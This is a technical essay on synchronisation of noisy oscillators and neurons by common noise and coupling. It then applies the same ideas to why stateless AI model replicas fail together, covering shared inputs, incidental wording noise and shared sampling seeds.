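Other results point to direct coupling. *Connexin36 mediates spike synchrony in olfactory bulb glomeruli* reports that gap junctions join mitral cells of the same glomerulus, whereas Ermentrout and colleagues had assumed that mitral cells are not directly connected. In mice without the protein that forms these junctions, the cells lost both their electrical coupling and their correlated spiking, even though they still shared a glomerulus. The missing protein also abolished some coupled responses to chemical signals, so the experiment did not remove electrical coupling alone. Still, if common input were enough by itself, some correlation should have remained.

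*Coherent olfactory bulb gamma oscillations arise from coupling independent columnar oscillators* (Peace, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the rhythm of the whole bulb to coupling. The paper concludes that columns of cells oscillate slowly on their own, and that inhibitory synapses join them into one faster rhythm. In slices, which have fewer sideways connections than an intact bulb, the rhythm stayed synchronised only over a limited distance. Common noise alone doesn't obviously explain that limit, though cutting a slice also removes some shared inputs.

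Common noise and coupling may operate in the same circuit. In the models that Marella and Ermentrout (2010) describe in *Amplification of Asynchronous Inhibition-Mediated Synchronization by Feedback in Recurrent Networks*, mitral cells that share granule cells receive correlated inhibition, which makes them fire closer together in time. Their joint firing then makes the next inhibition even more correlated. Blocking the granule cells would therefore remove both the common noise and the coupling. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep supplying the mitral cells with the same inhibitory events while preventing their spikes from affecting later inhibition.

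## When does common noise fail to synchronise, and what does coupling change?

Oscillators under common noise stay synchronised most of the time but occasionally slip out of phase if they have a little private noise or slightly different frequencies. Strong noise or a discontinuous phase sensitivity can desynchronise them completely. Coupling may strengthen or weaken the synchronising effect of common noise. Repulsive coupling can push the oscillators' average frequencies apart while common noise keeps their phases together.

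### Private noise, mismatch and phase slips

In their example with Z = sin φ and ω = 1, Teramae and Tanaka kept the common noise at D = 0.1 and gave each oscillator its own private noise with a strength of d = 0.001, a hundredth as much. The phases stayed close for long stretches, interrupted by occasional phase slips, in which the gap suddenly widened and one oscillator gained a whole cycle on the other before they settled together again.

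Common noise cannot open a gap between oscillators that are exactly in step. A private push can, and the common noise may then enlarge the new gap before closing it. Averaged over a cycle, common noise spreads a gap ψ at a rate of D(1 − cos ψ), which is zero at ψ = 0, while private noise spreads it at the rate d everywhere. The oscillators spend most of their time where the gap spreads slowest, and the share of time at each gap ψ is proportional to

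1/(D(1 − cos ψ) + d).

With Teramae and Tanaka's values, the gap is half the time below 0.14 radians, or about 2% of a cycle. It exceeds a quarter of a cycle about 4.5% of the time.

Ly and Ermentrout (2009), in *Synchronization dynamics of two coupled neural oscillators*, describe the mixture of shared and independent noise by the correlation c between the noises that two oscillators receive. When the oscillators are uncoupled, the long-run distribution of the gap between their phases depends only on c. The average cosine of this gap measures their alignment, and is 1 for oscillators in step and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.27 when c is 0.5, 0.63 when c is 0.9, and 0.87 when c is 0.99. Strengthening all the noise in the same proportion makes the oscillators fall into step and slip out of it faster, but leaves them no closer on average.

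The intervals between slips vary so widely that a short recording may contain several slips or none. Teramae and Tanaka found that the frequency of intervals falls with their length as a power law with exponent −3/2, so an interval ten times as long is about 32 times as rare. The logarithm of the gap behaves much like a random walk, and the times a random walk takes to return to its starting point follow a power law with the same exponent. If the power law held for intervals of any length, the average interval would be infinite, but private noise keeps reopening the gap and so cuts off the longest intervals.

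Oscillators with slightly different natural frequencies also slip, even without private noise. Suppose one completes 101 cycles in the time another takes for 100. Coupling or a shared periodic signal could pull both to a single frequency, but common noise does not. *Synchronization of coupled active rotators by common noise* (Dolmatova, Goldobin and Pikovsky, 2017) reports that the phases stay locked most of the time while the average frequencies keep their natural values. The faster oscillator therefore still gains one cycle in every hundred, but in sudden slips instead of gradually. *Interplay of the mechanisms of synchronization by common noise and global coupling* (Goldobin and Dolmatova, 2019) points out that this can help identify the mechanism, since common noise is the more likely cause if two units are usually in step but their average frequencies differ.

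### Jumps in the phase sensitivity

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model in which the voltage climbs towards a fixed level, I. When it reaches 1, the neuron fires and the voltage drops back to 0. Teramae and Tanaka set I to 2, which makes the voltage climb half as fast just before firing as just after. A small push just before firing therefore shifts the phase twice as far as the same push just after firing, so Z doubles over the cycle and halves when the neuron fires.

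If two of these neurons are almost in step, but one is just past the reset and the other just short of it, the same push shifts one twice as far as the other, however small the gap between them.

The jump also invalidates a step in the derivation of λ. The term D(ZZ′)′ averaged to zero because ZZ′ returned smoothly to its starting value, but the jump prevents that smooth return. Between firings, the term is now twice as large as the D(Z′)² subtracted from it, so the result changes from negative to positive.

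In Teramae and Tanaka's simulations, λ was indeed positive and rose with the strength of the noise. In one run, two neurons stayed synchronised until about time 170 and then slipped apart, although they received no private noise. The intervals between slips again followed the −3/2 law. These simulations used the phase equation, so they do not show what happens when common noise acts directly on the voltage. In the more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model, Z is smooth and λ stays negative.

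Jumps do not always prevent synchronisation. *Internal Reliability of Coupled Kuramoto-Sakaguchi Phase Oscillators* (Pikovsky, Bagnoli and Iubini, 2026) compares synchronisation by common noise with a test physicists use on simulated systems whose parts jump between discrete states, such as models of magnets. They start two copies in different states and run them with the same sequence of random numbers. In some systems the difference between the copies disappears, which is called healing, and in others it persists or spreads.

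### Strong noise

Pikovsky reports in *Synchronization by common noise* that strong enough common noise may desynchronise oscillators. Sato and colleagues proved that this can't happen in the phase equation, so the cause must be something the equation leaves out, above all an oscillator's distance from its cycle.

In the Stuart–Landau oscillator, also called the Hopf normal form, the speed of rotation can depend on distance from the cycle. The twist, b/a, is the strength of this dependence, b, divided by the strength of the pull back to the cycle, a. Suppose noise has left two oscillators at the same angle, one 10% outside the cycle and the other 10% inside. They rotate at different speeds as they return to the cycle. If the twist is 1, they end up 0.2 radians apart. If it is 10, they end up 2 radians apart, almost a third of a full turn.

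The same twist speeds up synchronisation when the noise is weak. For a cycle of radius 1 and equal noise on both variables, Teramae and Tanaka's formula gives λ = −D(1 + (b/a)²), so a twist of 2 makes the gap shrink five times as fast as no twist. But when the noise is strong enough to keep the oscillators away from their cycle, differences in speed can widen the gap faster than the noise closes it.

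Mathematicians have now proved much of this for the Hopf model. In *Hopf bifurcation with additive noise* (2017), Doan and Engel showed that oscillators with a small twist synchronise, and conjectured from simulations that synchronisation stops beyond a critical twist. In *Positive Lyapunov Exponent in the Hopf Normal Form with Additive Noise* (2022), Chemnitz and Engel proved that λ is positive when the twist is strong enough. In *Lyapunov exponents and shear-induced chaos for a Hopf bifurcation with additive noise* (2023), Baxendale found that λ grows in proportion to b^(2/3) for large b if the other parameters stay fixed. Baxendale also proved that below some value of b/a, λ is negative for any noise strength and any values of the other parameters. A computer-assisted proof in *Rigorous enclosure of Lyapunov exponents of stochastic flows* (2024) gives explicit bounds for the point where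 λ changes sign.

Even when λ is negative, there may be no fixed waiting time that guarantees two oscillators have converged. Doan and Engel call synchronisation uniform if one waiting time is enough for every run of the noise. They proved that it cannot be uniform if the system would oscillate without noise, or if the twist is strong. Almost every pair still converges eventually, but whatever time limit is set, some runs of the noise can keep a pair apart for longer.

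### Chaotic units

Without noise, two identical oscillators keep their initial phase gap, so their λ is zero and a little common noise is enough to make it negative. Chaotic units have a positive λ without noise, which means small differences between them grow. Common noise synchronises them only if it reverses that growth.

Common noise can synchronise units by changing where they spend their time. Suppose a small difference between two units doubles at 80% of steps and shrinks to a tenth at the other 20%. On average it grows, with a λ of about 0.09 per step. If noise moves the units around so that the proportions become 70% and 30%, λ falls to about −0.21, although no single step contracts more strongly than before. *Synchronization of Chaotic Systems by Common Random Forcing* describes this mechanism in simple mathematical maps. In one of its systems, λ reached about −0.2, but only under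 very strong noise.

In *Noise-induced synchronization and coherence resonance of a Hodgkin–Huxley model*, Zhou and Kurths (2003) found a similar mechanism in a chaotic model of temperature-sensitive neurons. After each burst of spikes, the neuron's state approaches a saddle point, an unstable resting state that attracts from some directions and repels in others. Differences between two neurons shrink as the neurons approach this point and grow as they leave. Without noise, the neurons leave so slowly that the differences grow overall. Common noise pushes the neurons away sooner, so they spend less time where differences grow, and differences still shrink during the approach. At a noise level of about 3.5, λ turned negative, and two neurons that began in different states soon produced identical spikes.

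Zhou and Kurths offer this as an explanation for Mainen and Sejnowski's recordings from rat cortex. They think constant current had made the cells chaotic. The recordings cannot confirm this explanation, because private noise inside the cells would explain the drift in spike times equally well.

Not every chaotic system responds in this way. Zhou and Kurths mention Rössler oscillators, a standard chaotic system in which nobody had observed complete synchronisation by a common random signal. *Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems* notes that no general rule predicts which systems will synchronise and at what noise level, so one has to calculate λ for each system. A single noisy unit is enough to do this, since identical units synchronise exactly when λ is negative in one of them.

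Regions in which differences grow remain when λ becomes negative. Two identical neurons under the same noise can pass through these regions and stay synchronised once the difference between them is almost zero. But if the neurons or their inputs differ even slightly, there is always a small difference for these regions to magnify, and bursts of disagreement interrupt synchrony. When Zhou and Kurths changed one neuron's leakage parameter by 5%, the synchronisation error stayed large at noise levels well above the threshold. Lowering the correlation between the two inputs from 1 to 0.98 also reduced synchrony considerably.

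λ cannot reveal when these bursts will occur. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) instead maps where differences shrink and where they grow in a simple model neuron. A network of n such neurons has 2ⁿ regions of contraction, separated by one of expansion. The map also yields conditions that are sufficient to guarantee convergence over a limited time.

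### Coupling and common noise together

Goldobin and Dolmatova combine common noise with global coupling, in which every oscillator acts equally on every other. The coupling strength, μ, is positive if the oscillators attract one another and negative if they repel. With ε for the strength of the common noise, a small deviation from the synchronised group changes at the rate

λ = −μ − ε²/2.

For Z = sin φ, ε² equals D, so without coupling the formula gives −D/2, as before. If D is 0.1, attractive coupling of 0.05 doubles the rate of convergence. Repulsive coupling weaker than 0.05 slows convergence, and stronger repulsive coupling makes the synchronised state unstable.

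The average gap can behave differently from the typical gap, which λ describes. Without coupling, the average size of a small gap over many runs stays constant, because large growth in a few runs offsets shrinkage in many others. Attractive coupling makes this average shrink at the rate μ. The average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps, shrinks only if μ exceeds ε²/2.

Private noise turns these rare runs into a lasting risk of large deviations. If attractive coupling alone holds the group together, weak private noise scatters the phases in a Gaussian, or bell curve, so large deviations are extremely rare. If common noise also acts, the probability density of a deviation θ falls only as 1/|θ|^(2(1+m)), where m = μ/ε². Without coupling, m is 0 and the density falls as the inverse square. Deviations of more than ten times the median then occur about 6% of the time, as long as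 they are still small compared with a cycle. In a Gaussian with the same median, they would occur less than once in ten billion times. Attractive coupling thins the tails, but they still follow a power law if there is any common noise.

Coupling also changes the oscillators' average frequencies. In the same example with D = 0.1, an oscillator whose natural frequency is 0.001 above the group's average keeps that lead without coupling. Attractive coupling of 0.025 reduces the lead to about 0.00015, according to Goldobin and Dolmatova's scaling law, while repulsive coupling of the same strength increases it to about 0.0034. In the repulsive case λ is still −0.025, so the oscillators stay in step most of the time even though their average frequencies are further apart.

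This frequency repulsion comes from the slips. When the oscillators are almost exactly in step, common noise hardly affects the gap between them, so the one with the higher natural frequency takes the lead. Repulsive coupling helps this lead grow into a full slip. The slips become more frequent and all go in the same direction, so the fast oscillator runs even faster. Without common noise, repulsive coupling barely changes the oscillators' frequencies, because they scatter around the cycle and their influences cancel out.

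Common noise can also prevent coupled oscillators from locking to the same frequency. In a simulation of 201 oscillators without common noise, strong enough attraction gave them all the same frequency. Goldobin and Dolmatova found that under common noise this was impossible at any coupling strength. Among 200 slightly different neurons, Zhou and Kurths found that common noise made weakly coupled neurons fire together much more, but kept strongly coupled ones from locking perfectly.

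The formula for λ assumes weak noise and coupling that vanishes when two oscillators are in the same state. Other systems can behave differently. *Interplay between couplings and common noise in phase synchronization* (2008) studies two oscillators in which coupling and common noise hinder each other, so common noise synchronises them best without coupling. *Synchrony breakdown and noise-induced oscillation death* (2019) studies tiny magnetic oscillators wired in series. Weak noise in their shared current sometimes made λ slightly negative, but stronger noise mostly raised it, and overall the noise did not help the oscillators synchronise.

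### Coupled pairs and passive copies

Coupled oscillators may have a second stable arrangement besides synchrony. Ly and Ermentrout used phase equations to study two weakly coupled neurons that, without noise, always end up in anti-phase, firing half a cycle apart. Shared noise can make synchrony stable as well, and which state the neurons settle into then depends on where they start. A more detailed model of two cells joined by synapses behaved as the phase equations predicted.

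In a coupled network, equal input also does not guarantee equal behaviour. Pikovsky and colleagues study passive copies, which receive a network's signals without influencing it. They choose one oscillator in a network, start a copy of it in a different state, and feed the copy exactly the input that the original receives. The copy does not always converge to the original.

Their simplest example has two oscillators with equal frequencies. A "conformist" is attracted to its partner with strength 2, and a "contrarian" is repelled by the conformist with strength 1. The attraction is stronger, so the two synchronise. A copy of the conformist synchronises with them, but a copy of the contrarian moves to the opposite side of the cycle and stays there. The original contrarian could not do this because the conformist followed it, changing the input it received, whereas the conformist does not follow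 the copy. Using a passive copy to reconstruct the hidden state of such a contrarian would therefore give the wrong answer, even with perfect knowledge of its equations and input.

Differences between coupled units, and private noise, sometimes help them synchronise. *Stabilizing synchrony by inhomogeneity* (Bolhasani and Valizadeh, 2015) describes two neurons that exchange pulses of unequal strength, which can only advance the receiving neuron's phase. If the neurons are identical, they return to synchrony after a small phase shift in one direction but drift away after a shift in the other, so even the slightest private noise causes slips. A small difference in firing rate creates a stable state in which one neuron fires shortly after the other. Slips then become rarer, but too large a difference prevents the neurons from locking.

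Meng and Riecke (2018), in *Synchronization by uncorrelated noise*, describe networks of strongly coupled inhibitory oscillators whose rhythms synchronise across networks even though each oscillator receives independent noise. The noise reduces synchrony within each network, which allows the network to follow another network's rhythm over a wider range of frequencies. The networks must still be connected, because independent noise gives them no common signal.

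The table applies to weak noise, a smooth Z that does not repeat within a cycle, and the global coupling of Goldobin and Dolmatova. "Weak" repulsion means a strength below ε²/2.

| Common noise | Private noise | Mismatch | Coupling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | None | Complete synchrony |
| Yes | A little | No | None | In step most of the time, with slips in both directions |
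| Yes | No | Small | None | In step most of the time; average frequencies unchanged |
| No | Yes | No | None | Phases unrelated |
| No | A little | No | Attractive | Close together; large deviations extremely rare |
| No | No | Small | Attractive, strong enough | Frequencies lock |
| Yes | A little | No | Attractive | Close together; large deviations rarer than without coupling |
| Yes | A little | Small | Attractive | Frequencies move closer but do not lock |
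| Yes | No | No | Weakly repulsive | Complete synchrony, reached more slowly |
| Yes | A little | Small | Weakly repulsive | In step most of the time; frequencies move apart |
| Yes | Any | Any | Repulsive beyond ε²/2 | Synchronised state unstable |

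## Do stateless replicas need to synchronise in order to fail together?

Stateless replicas do not need to synchronise to fail together. It is enough that they receive the same inputs and that the model is more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. This can happen from the first request, before any differences between the replicas have had time to shrink. How often they fail together depends on whether they share only the task, its exact wording as well, or even the random draws.

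### Why the same input is enough

Let p(x) be the probability that a replica fails on input x. All replicas have the same weights, so p(x) is the same for each of them. If two replicas draw their sampling noise separately, their failures on a given x are independent, and both fail with probability p(x)².

Now average over all inputs, writing E for this average and p̄ for the average of p(x). Two replicas both fail with probability E[p²]. If their failures were independent, the probability would be p̄². The difference is the covariance of their failures, and it equals the variance of p(x) across inputs:

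Cov = E[p²] − p̄² = Var(p).

Each replica either fails or succeeds, so its own variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing by this gives the failure correlation,

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

Suppose a replica fails 90% of the time on a hard tenth of its inputs and 2% of the time on the rest. Then p̄ is 10.8% and ρ is about 0.72. Two replicas both fail on 8.1% of inputs, compared with 1.2% if they were independent. Ten replicas count as about 1.3 independent ones. All ten fail on 3.5% of inputs, because a tenth of inputs are hard and all ten fail on 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of those. Ten independent replicas with the same average failure rate would all fail on about 2 inputs in 10 billion.

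Correlation does not change the average failure rate, but it concentrates the failures on fewer inputs. Each replica still fails on 10.8% of inputs, so ten replicas produce an average of 1.08 failures per input. At least one of the ten fails on 26% of inputs, compared with 68% if they were independent. Correlated copies are therefore better for a company that is harmed by every input on which any copy fails, but much worse for one that needs at least one copy to be right.

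This calculation does not depend on time. Shuffling the inputs would leave ρ unchanged, and ρ applies to the first input as much as to the thousandth. Stateless replicas keep nothing from one input to the next that could converge as the oscillators' phases did, so λ is not defined for them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the formula at NASA, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, for programs that different people write independently to the same specification. Engineers hoped that such programs would rarely fail at the same time, so that a majority vote would correct most errors. The paper showed that the programs still fail together if some inputs are harder for programmers to handle correctly than others, even when the programmers have no contact with each other.

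Two coins can be correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, each coin might land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins always share the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

In their model, programs are picked at random, but each one then treats a given input the same way every time. Two particular programs may therefore fail on entirely different inputs, which makes their correlation negative. A replica makes new random draws for every answer. Two replicas with separate draws have the same p(x), so the covariance of their failures is the variance of p(x). A variance cannot be negative, so their ρ is never below 0.

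### Between no correlation and complete correlation

Eckhardt and Lee also proved that failures are independent only if the failure probability is the same on almost every input. If a model failed on 5% of attempts at every input, ρ would be 0, and its replicas would fail independently even though they shared all their weights. Shared weights give replicas the same failure rate, but they make failures coincide only if p(x) varies and the replicas receive related inputs.

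At the other extreme, the output is deterministic and p(x) is always 0 or 1. Then p² equals p, so Var(p) equals p̄(1 − p̄) and ρ is 1. Lowering the temperature moves a model towards this limit, but it also changes p(x), so it may raise or lower the average failure rate.

Between these limits, ρ is the share of the total variation in success and failure that comes from differences between inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this part the data variance and the rest, which comes from sampling, the prediction variance. In the worked example, the data variance is 0.070 and the prediction variance is 0.027, so the data variance is 72% of the total. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calls the same ratio the intraclass correlation and reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents on one benchmark.

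Repeated runs of one model on one task can stand in for replicas, much as repeated trials on one neuron stood in for a group of neurons. In such runs, current models fall between the two limits. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on business workflows and found that GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 91% of tasks, but succeeded every time on only 31%. On 60% of tasks, therefore, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so p(x) was neither 0 nor 1.

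Some models are closer to deterministic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same program all five times on 122 of 164 short programming tasks. No OpenAI model in the same comparison did so on more than 16. *One Success Isn't Reliability* treats the Claude figure with caution because Claude's request settings are unconfirmed.

Models with similar success rates can also differ in how their successes are distributed across tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task in an unfamiliar codebase. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 23.4% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 26.6%. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks and on at least one attempt for 36 tasks. The corresponding counts for Claude Opus 5.5 were 9 and 47. GPT-6 Astra's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks, so its copies would succeed and fail together more often than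 copies of Claude Opus 5.5.

How often runs fail together also depends on the kind of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026) ran data-science agents three times on each task. When an agent made a data-science mistake at least once, it failed in that way on all three runs 52% of the time. The figure was 36% for reasoning mistakes and 8% for problems with tools or the running program. Tool problems therefore behaved almost like private noise, although a tool breakdown that affected all copies at once would be common noise.

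A high consistency score is not evidence that copies of an agent fail together. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency on each task from 0, if it succeeds half the time, to 1, if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that fails on 2% of attempts at every task would score 0.92, because it nearly always succeeds, yet its copies' failures would be uncorrelated (ρ = 0).

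### More than two replicas

All N replicas fail together with probability E[pᴺ], which depends heavily on the few inputs where p(x) is highest. For groups larger than two, the correlation between pairs, ρ, does not determine this probability, so a group can have a small ρ and still fail together far more often than independence would suggest.

Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs, and ρ is about 0.03 by the formula above. Yet a majority of five programs fails only about a hundred times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. To get the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, an engineer would need 17 programs instead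 of five.

A simple model with the right ρ can still give the wrong failure rate for a group. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) assume that with probability ρ all agents succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they act independently. With ρ = 0.72 and a failure rate of 10.8%, ten such agents would all fail on 7.8% of inputs. That is more than twice the 3.5% in the worked example, although the pairwise correlation is the same in both.

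Adding copies to a majority vote also helps only up to a point. As the number of copies grows, the majority almost always fails on inputs where p(x) is above one half and almost never on inputs where it is below. In the worked example, a majority of three copies fails on 9.8% of inputs, only slightly less than the 10.8% for a single copy. Five copies fail on 9.9%, and adding more raises the failure rate towards 10%, the share of hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar case in which seven programs did better than any larger number.

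### Hard tasks and incidental noise

An input is hard for a replica either because of the task itself or because of incidental details that should not affect the answer, such as a typo, an extra space or the order of the fields in a record. Let t be the task and s the details. The variance of p then splits into two parts:

Var(p) = Var(E[p | t]) + E[Var(p | t)].

The first part measures how much p differs between tasks after averaging over all the details that could accompany each task. The second measures how much p changes with the details of a single task, averaged over tasks.

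The covariance between two replicas contains both parts when they receive the same task with the same details, but only the first part when the details are drawn independently for each replica. The total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), is the same in both cases, so shared incidental noise raises ρ by the second part divided by this total.

Suppose the hard tenth of inputs in the worked example has two sources. The model fails 90% of the time on 5% of tasks, whatever the details. On another 10% of tasks, half of the possible details raise the failure rate to 90% and the other half leave it at 2%. All other tasks have a failure rate of 2%. The average failure rate is still 10.8%, and ρ is still 0.72 for replicas that share both task and details. If each replica gets its own details, ρ falls to 0.52, and the chance that all ten fail falls from 3.5% to 1.7%. The shared details therefore account for 0.20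 of the correlation, and the tasks account for the rest.

This second part is the closest equivalent, for stateless replicas, to the oscillators' common noise. It makes the replicas fail together more often, but it affects each answer separately, so the replicas do not become more alike over time.

The invoice replicas, by contrast, have different tasks but share noise. Suppose the exchange-rate feed is wrong on 1% of mornings and every payment then fails, while on other mornings each payment fails with probability 2%, independently of the others. The failure rate is about 3%, and the correlation between two payments on the same morning is 0.33, even though no two replicas handle the same invoice. At that correlation, a thousand replicas count as about three independent ones. Giving every replica its own feed, with errors on separate mornings, would remove this correlation.

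Some of the variation between tasks is unrelated to a model's particular weights. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two different models are more likely to fail together on difficult tasks even if they are independent at any given level of difficulty. It estimates a task's difficulty from the failures of other models and treats a joint failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of a shared blind spot.

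For two different models, the covariance of their failures is the covariance of their failure probabilities, p₁(x) and p₂(x). If these have equal variance, the covariance is greatest when they rise and fall together exactly, as they do for replicas. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the work of Eckhardt and Lee to programs written by different methods and finds that they fail together less often. Shared weights therefore add to the covariance the part of Var(p) that a differently built model would not share.

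### How much do incidental changes matter?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured almost the split described above. They changed the form of questions from well-known tests without changing the right answer. Some versions contained typos, or words that were split or run together. Others had extra quotation marks or blank lines around the question, added a persona or an emotional phrase, or reworded the question. An AI judge checked 2,400 of the altered questions, concentrating on the changes most likely to affect meaning, and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed for the answer.

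Romanou and colleagues recorded whether each model answered each version of each question correctly. They then divided the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Variance between versions made up about half of the total in most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025.

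We can convert these shares to ρ by treating the models as deterministic, which is roughly how Romanou and colleagues ran them. Replicas given identical text would have a ρ of 1. If each received its own version of the question, ρ would fall to about 0.75 or somewhat less for the commercial models and to about 0.5 for most of the open-weight ones. Most of the correlation between copies of the commercial models would therefore remain even if each copy received its own incidental noise.

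The share due to wording is probably smaller in ordinary use. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any variation from sampling is counted as variation from wording, and they describe their figures as upper bounds. Some of their changes were also severe. The default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered, a far higher rate than in most business documents. With lighter noise, p(x) would vary less between versions of a task, and sharing the noise would add less to ρ.

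The result also depends on the test: variation between versions dominated on MMLU and GPQA, which test academic knowledge, but differences between questions dominated on four others. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the content of some tests is now easy enough for models that the form of the question has become the main cause of errors. If so, shared incidental noise may account for a larger proportion of the remaining correlation on tasks that a model has otherwise mastered, although joint failures there would be rarer.

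Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Newer models may be less sensitive to these errors, but higher accuracy alone would not prove that they are.

An agent's accuracy can stay the same under rephrasing even if it fails on different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rephrasing by dividing an agent's accuracy on rephrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals. If rephrasing makes the agent fail on ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the ratio is still 1. When replicas each receive a different wording, this shift in which tasks fail is what lowers ρ.

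A better experiment would try every task in several wordings and run each wording several times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out such a design, which separates the variation due to task, wording and repetition. The task's share of the variation gives ρ for replicas that share only the task, and adding the wording's share gives ρ for replicas that also share the wording. The repeated runs isolate the sampling noise, which Romanou and colleagues could not separate from the effect of wording.

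### Sharing the random draws

So far we have assumed that each replica makes its own random draws. If replicas with the same weights and input also share the same draws, they pick the same token at every step and so produce the same answer, apart from rare hardware rounding differences. Their ρ is then 1, even when p(x) is the same for every input and separate draws would give a ρ of 0.

The table applies this to ten replicas in the worked example, with the hard inputs divided between tasks and details as above. Each replica fails on 10.8% of inputs in every row.

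| What the ten replicas share | ρ | N_eff | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, with unrelated inputs | 0 | 10 | 2 in 10 billion |
| Weights and task | 0.52 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Weights, task and incidental details | 0.72 | 1.3 | 3.5% |
| Weights, task, details and random draws | 1 | 1 | 10.8% |

Shared draws can also make replicas agree when their contexts differ slightly. How well this works depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. A common method is Gumbel-max sampling, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use to work out what a model would have written if an earlier word had been different. For every possible token i, the sampler adds a random number Uᵢ to the logarithm of the token's probability pᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

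chosen token = the i with the largest ln pᵢ + Uᵢ.

The numbers Uᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With these numbers, each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. The method works like giving every token a random waiting time and choosing the token with the shortest. A token twice as probable as another has half the average waiting time and is chosen twice as often.

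In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give two models the same random numbers Uᵢ at every step. They call this coupled generation, although the models only receive common noise and do not influence each other. Sharing the numbers changes how the two models' answers pair up but not the distribution of each model's answers, so the average failure rate stays the same.

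Suppose the contexts of two replicas differ slightly, so that one gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The first replica picks the first token whenever U₂ − U₁ is below ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the second does so whenever it is below ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.201. If they share the draws, they disagree only when U₂ − U₁ falls between these values, which happens 5% of the time, so they agree on 95% of tokens. With separate draws they agree on 51% (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45).

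Chatzi and colleagues call the property behind this result counterfactual stability. Given the same random draws, a sampler that picked a token under one set of probabilities will pick it again under a different set unless another token has become more likely relative to it. For example, if it picked the first of two tokens when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would pick that token again at 0.7 and 0.3. The guarantee can fail if the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as is common. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect shared draws to make texts more similar even without the guarantee, but less so.

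Replicas that usually agree on each token can still produce different long answers. If two replicas agreed with probability 95% at every step, 100 tokens would all match only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), and the first disagreement would come after about 20 tokens on average. In practice, many tokens are almost certain given the preceding text, so agreement can be higher. At 99.9% per token, 100 tokens would all match about 90% of the time. Once the replicas pick different tokens, their contexts differ more than before, so later agreement may become less likely. Whether their texts can converge again depends on what each replica retains from earlier steps, so it is a question about replicas with memory.

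Replicas that share a seed can also lose the alignment between their random draws. If one replica inserted an extra word, each later draw would apply to a different part of the sentence in each replica. Chatzi and colleagues describe a similar problem with restarting a model partway through an answer. Reusing the same seed does not reproduce the rest of the answer, because the first draw then goes to a later token. They avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at every step.

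Two outputs can differ and still both succeed or both fail, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that shared draws make this more likely. They gave multiple-choice computer science questions to two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With shared draws, the models' scores on the same question were positively correlated on average. The correlation practically disappeared for very different models.

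In another test, a third model judged answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it. Shared draws produced 24% more ties. Replicas of one model with slightly different contexts probably resemble this last pair most closely. Sharing the draws should therefore make their failures more alike, even when their answers are worded differently.

### Do deployed services share random numbers?

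According to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, setting the same seed before an operation that uses random numbers gives identical results. PyTorch's standard sampler uses the Gumbel-max method, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, so two programs with the same seed can share the draws described above without any special code.

Servers may even start with the same seed by default. Developers of vLLM, an open-source program that many organisations could use to run their own models, changed its default seed to 0 so that several processors working on one answer would pick the same tokens. They noted that the first few outputs could now match from one run to the next. Two freshly started servers that received the same requests in the same order could therefore begin with the same draws, even if nobody intended it.

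The match is unlikely to last on a busy service. Servers receive different requests at different times, group them differently and use up random numbers at different rates. According to an earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the online server did not support reproducible results because its scheduling was almost impossible to make deterministic. The newer version describes an optional setting, batch invariance, which stops the scheduling from affecting the output. Even with this setting, vLLM guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and software version.

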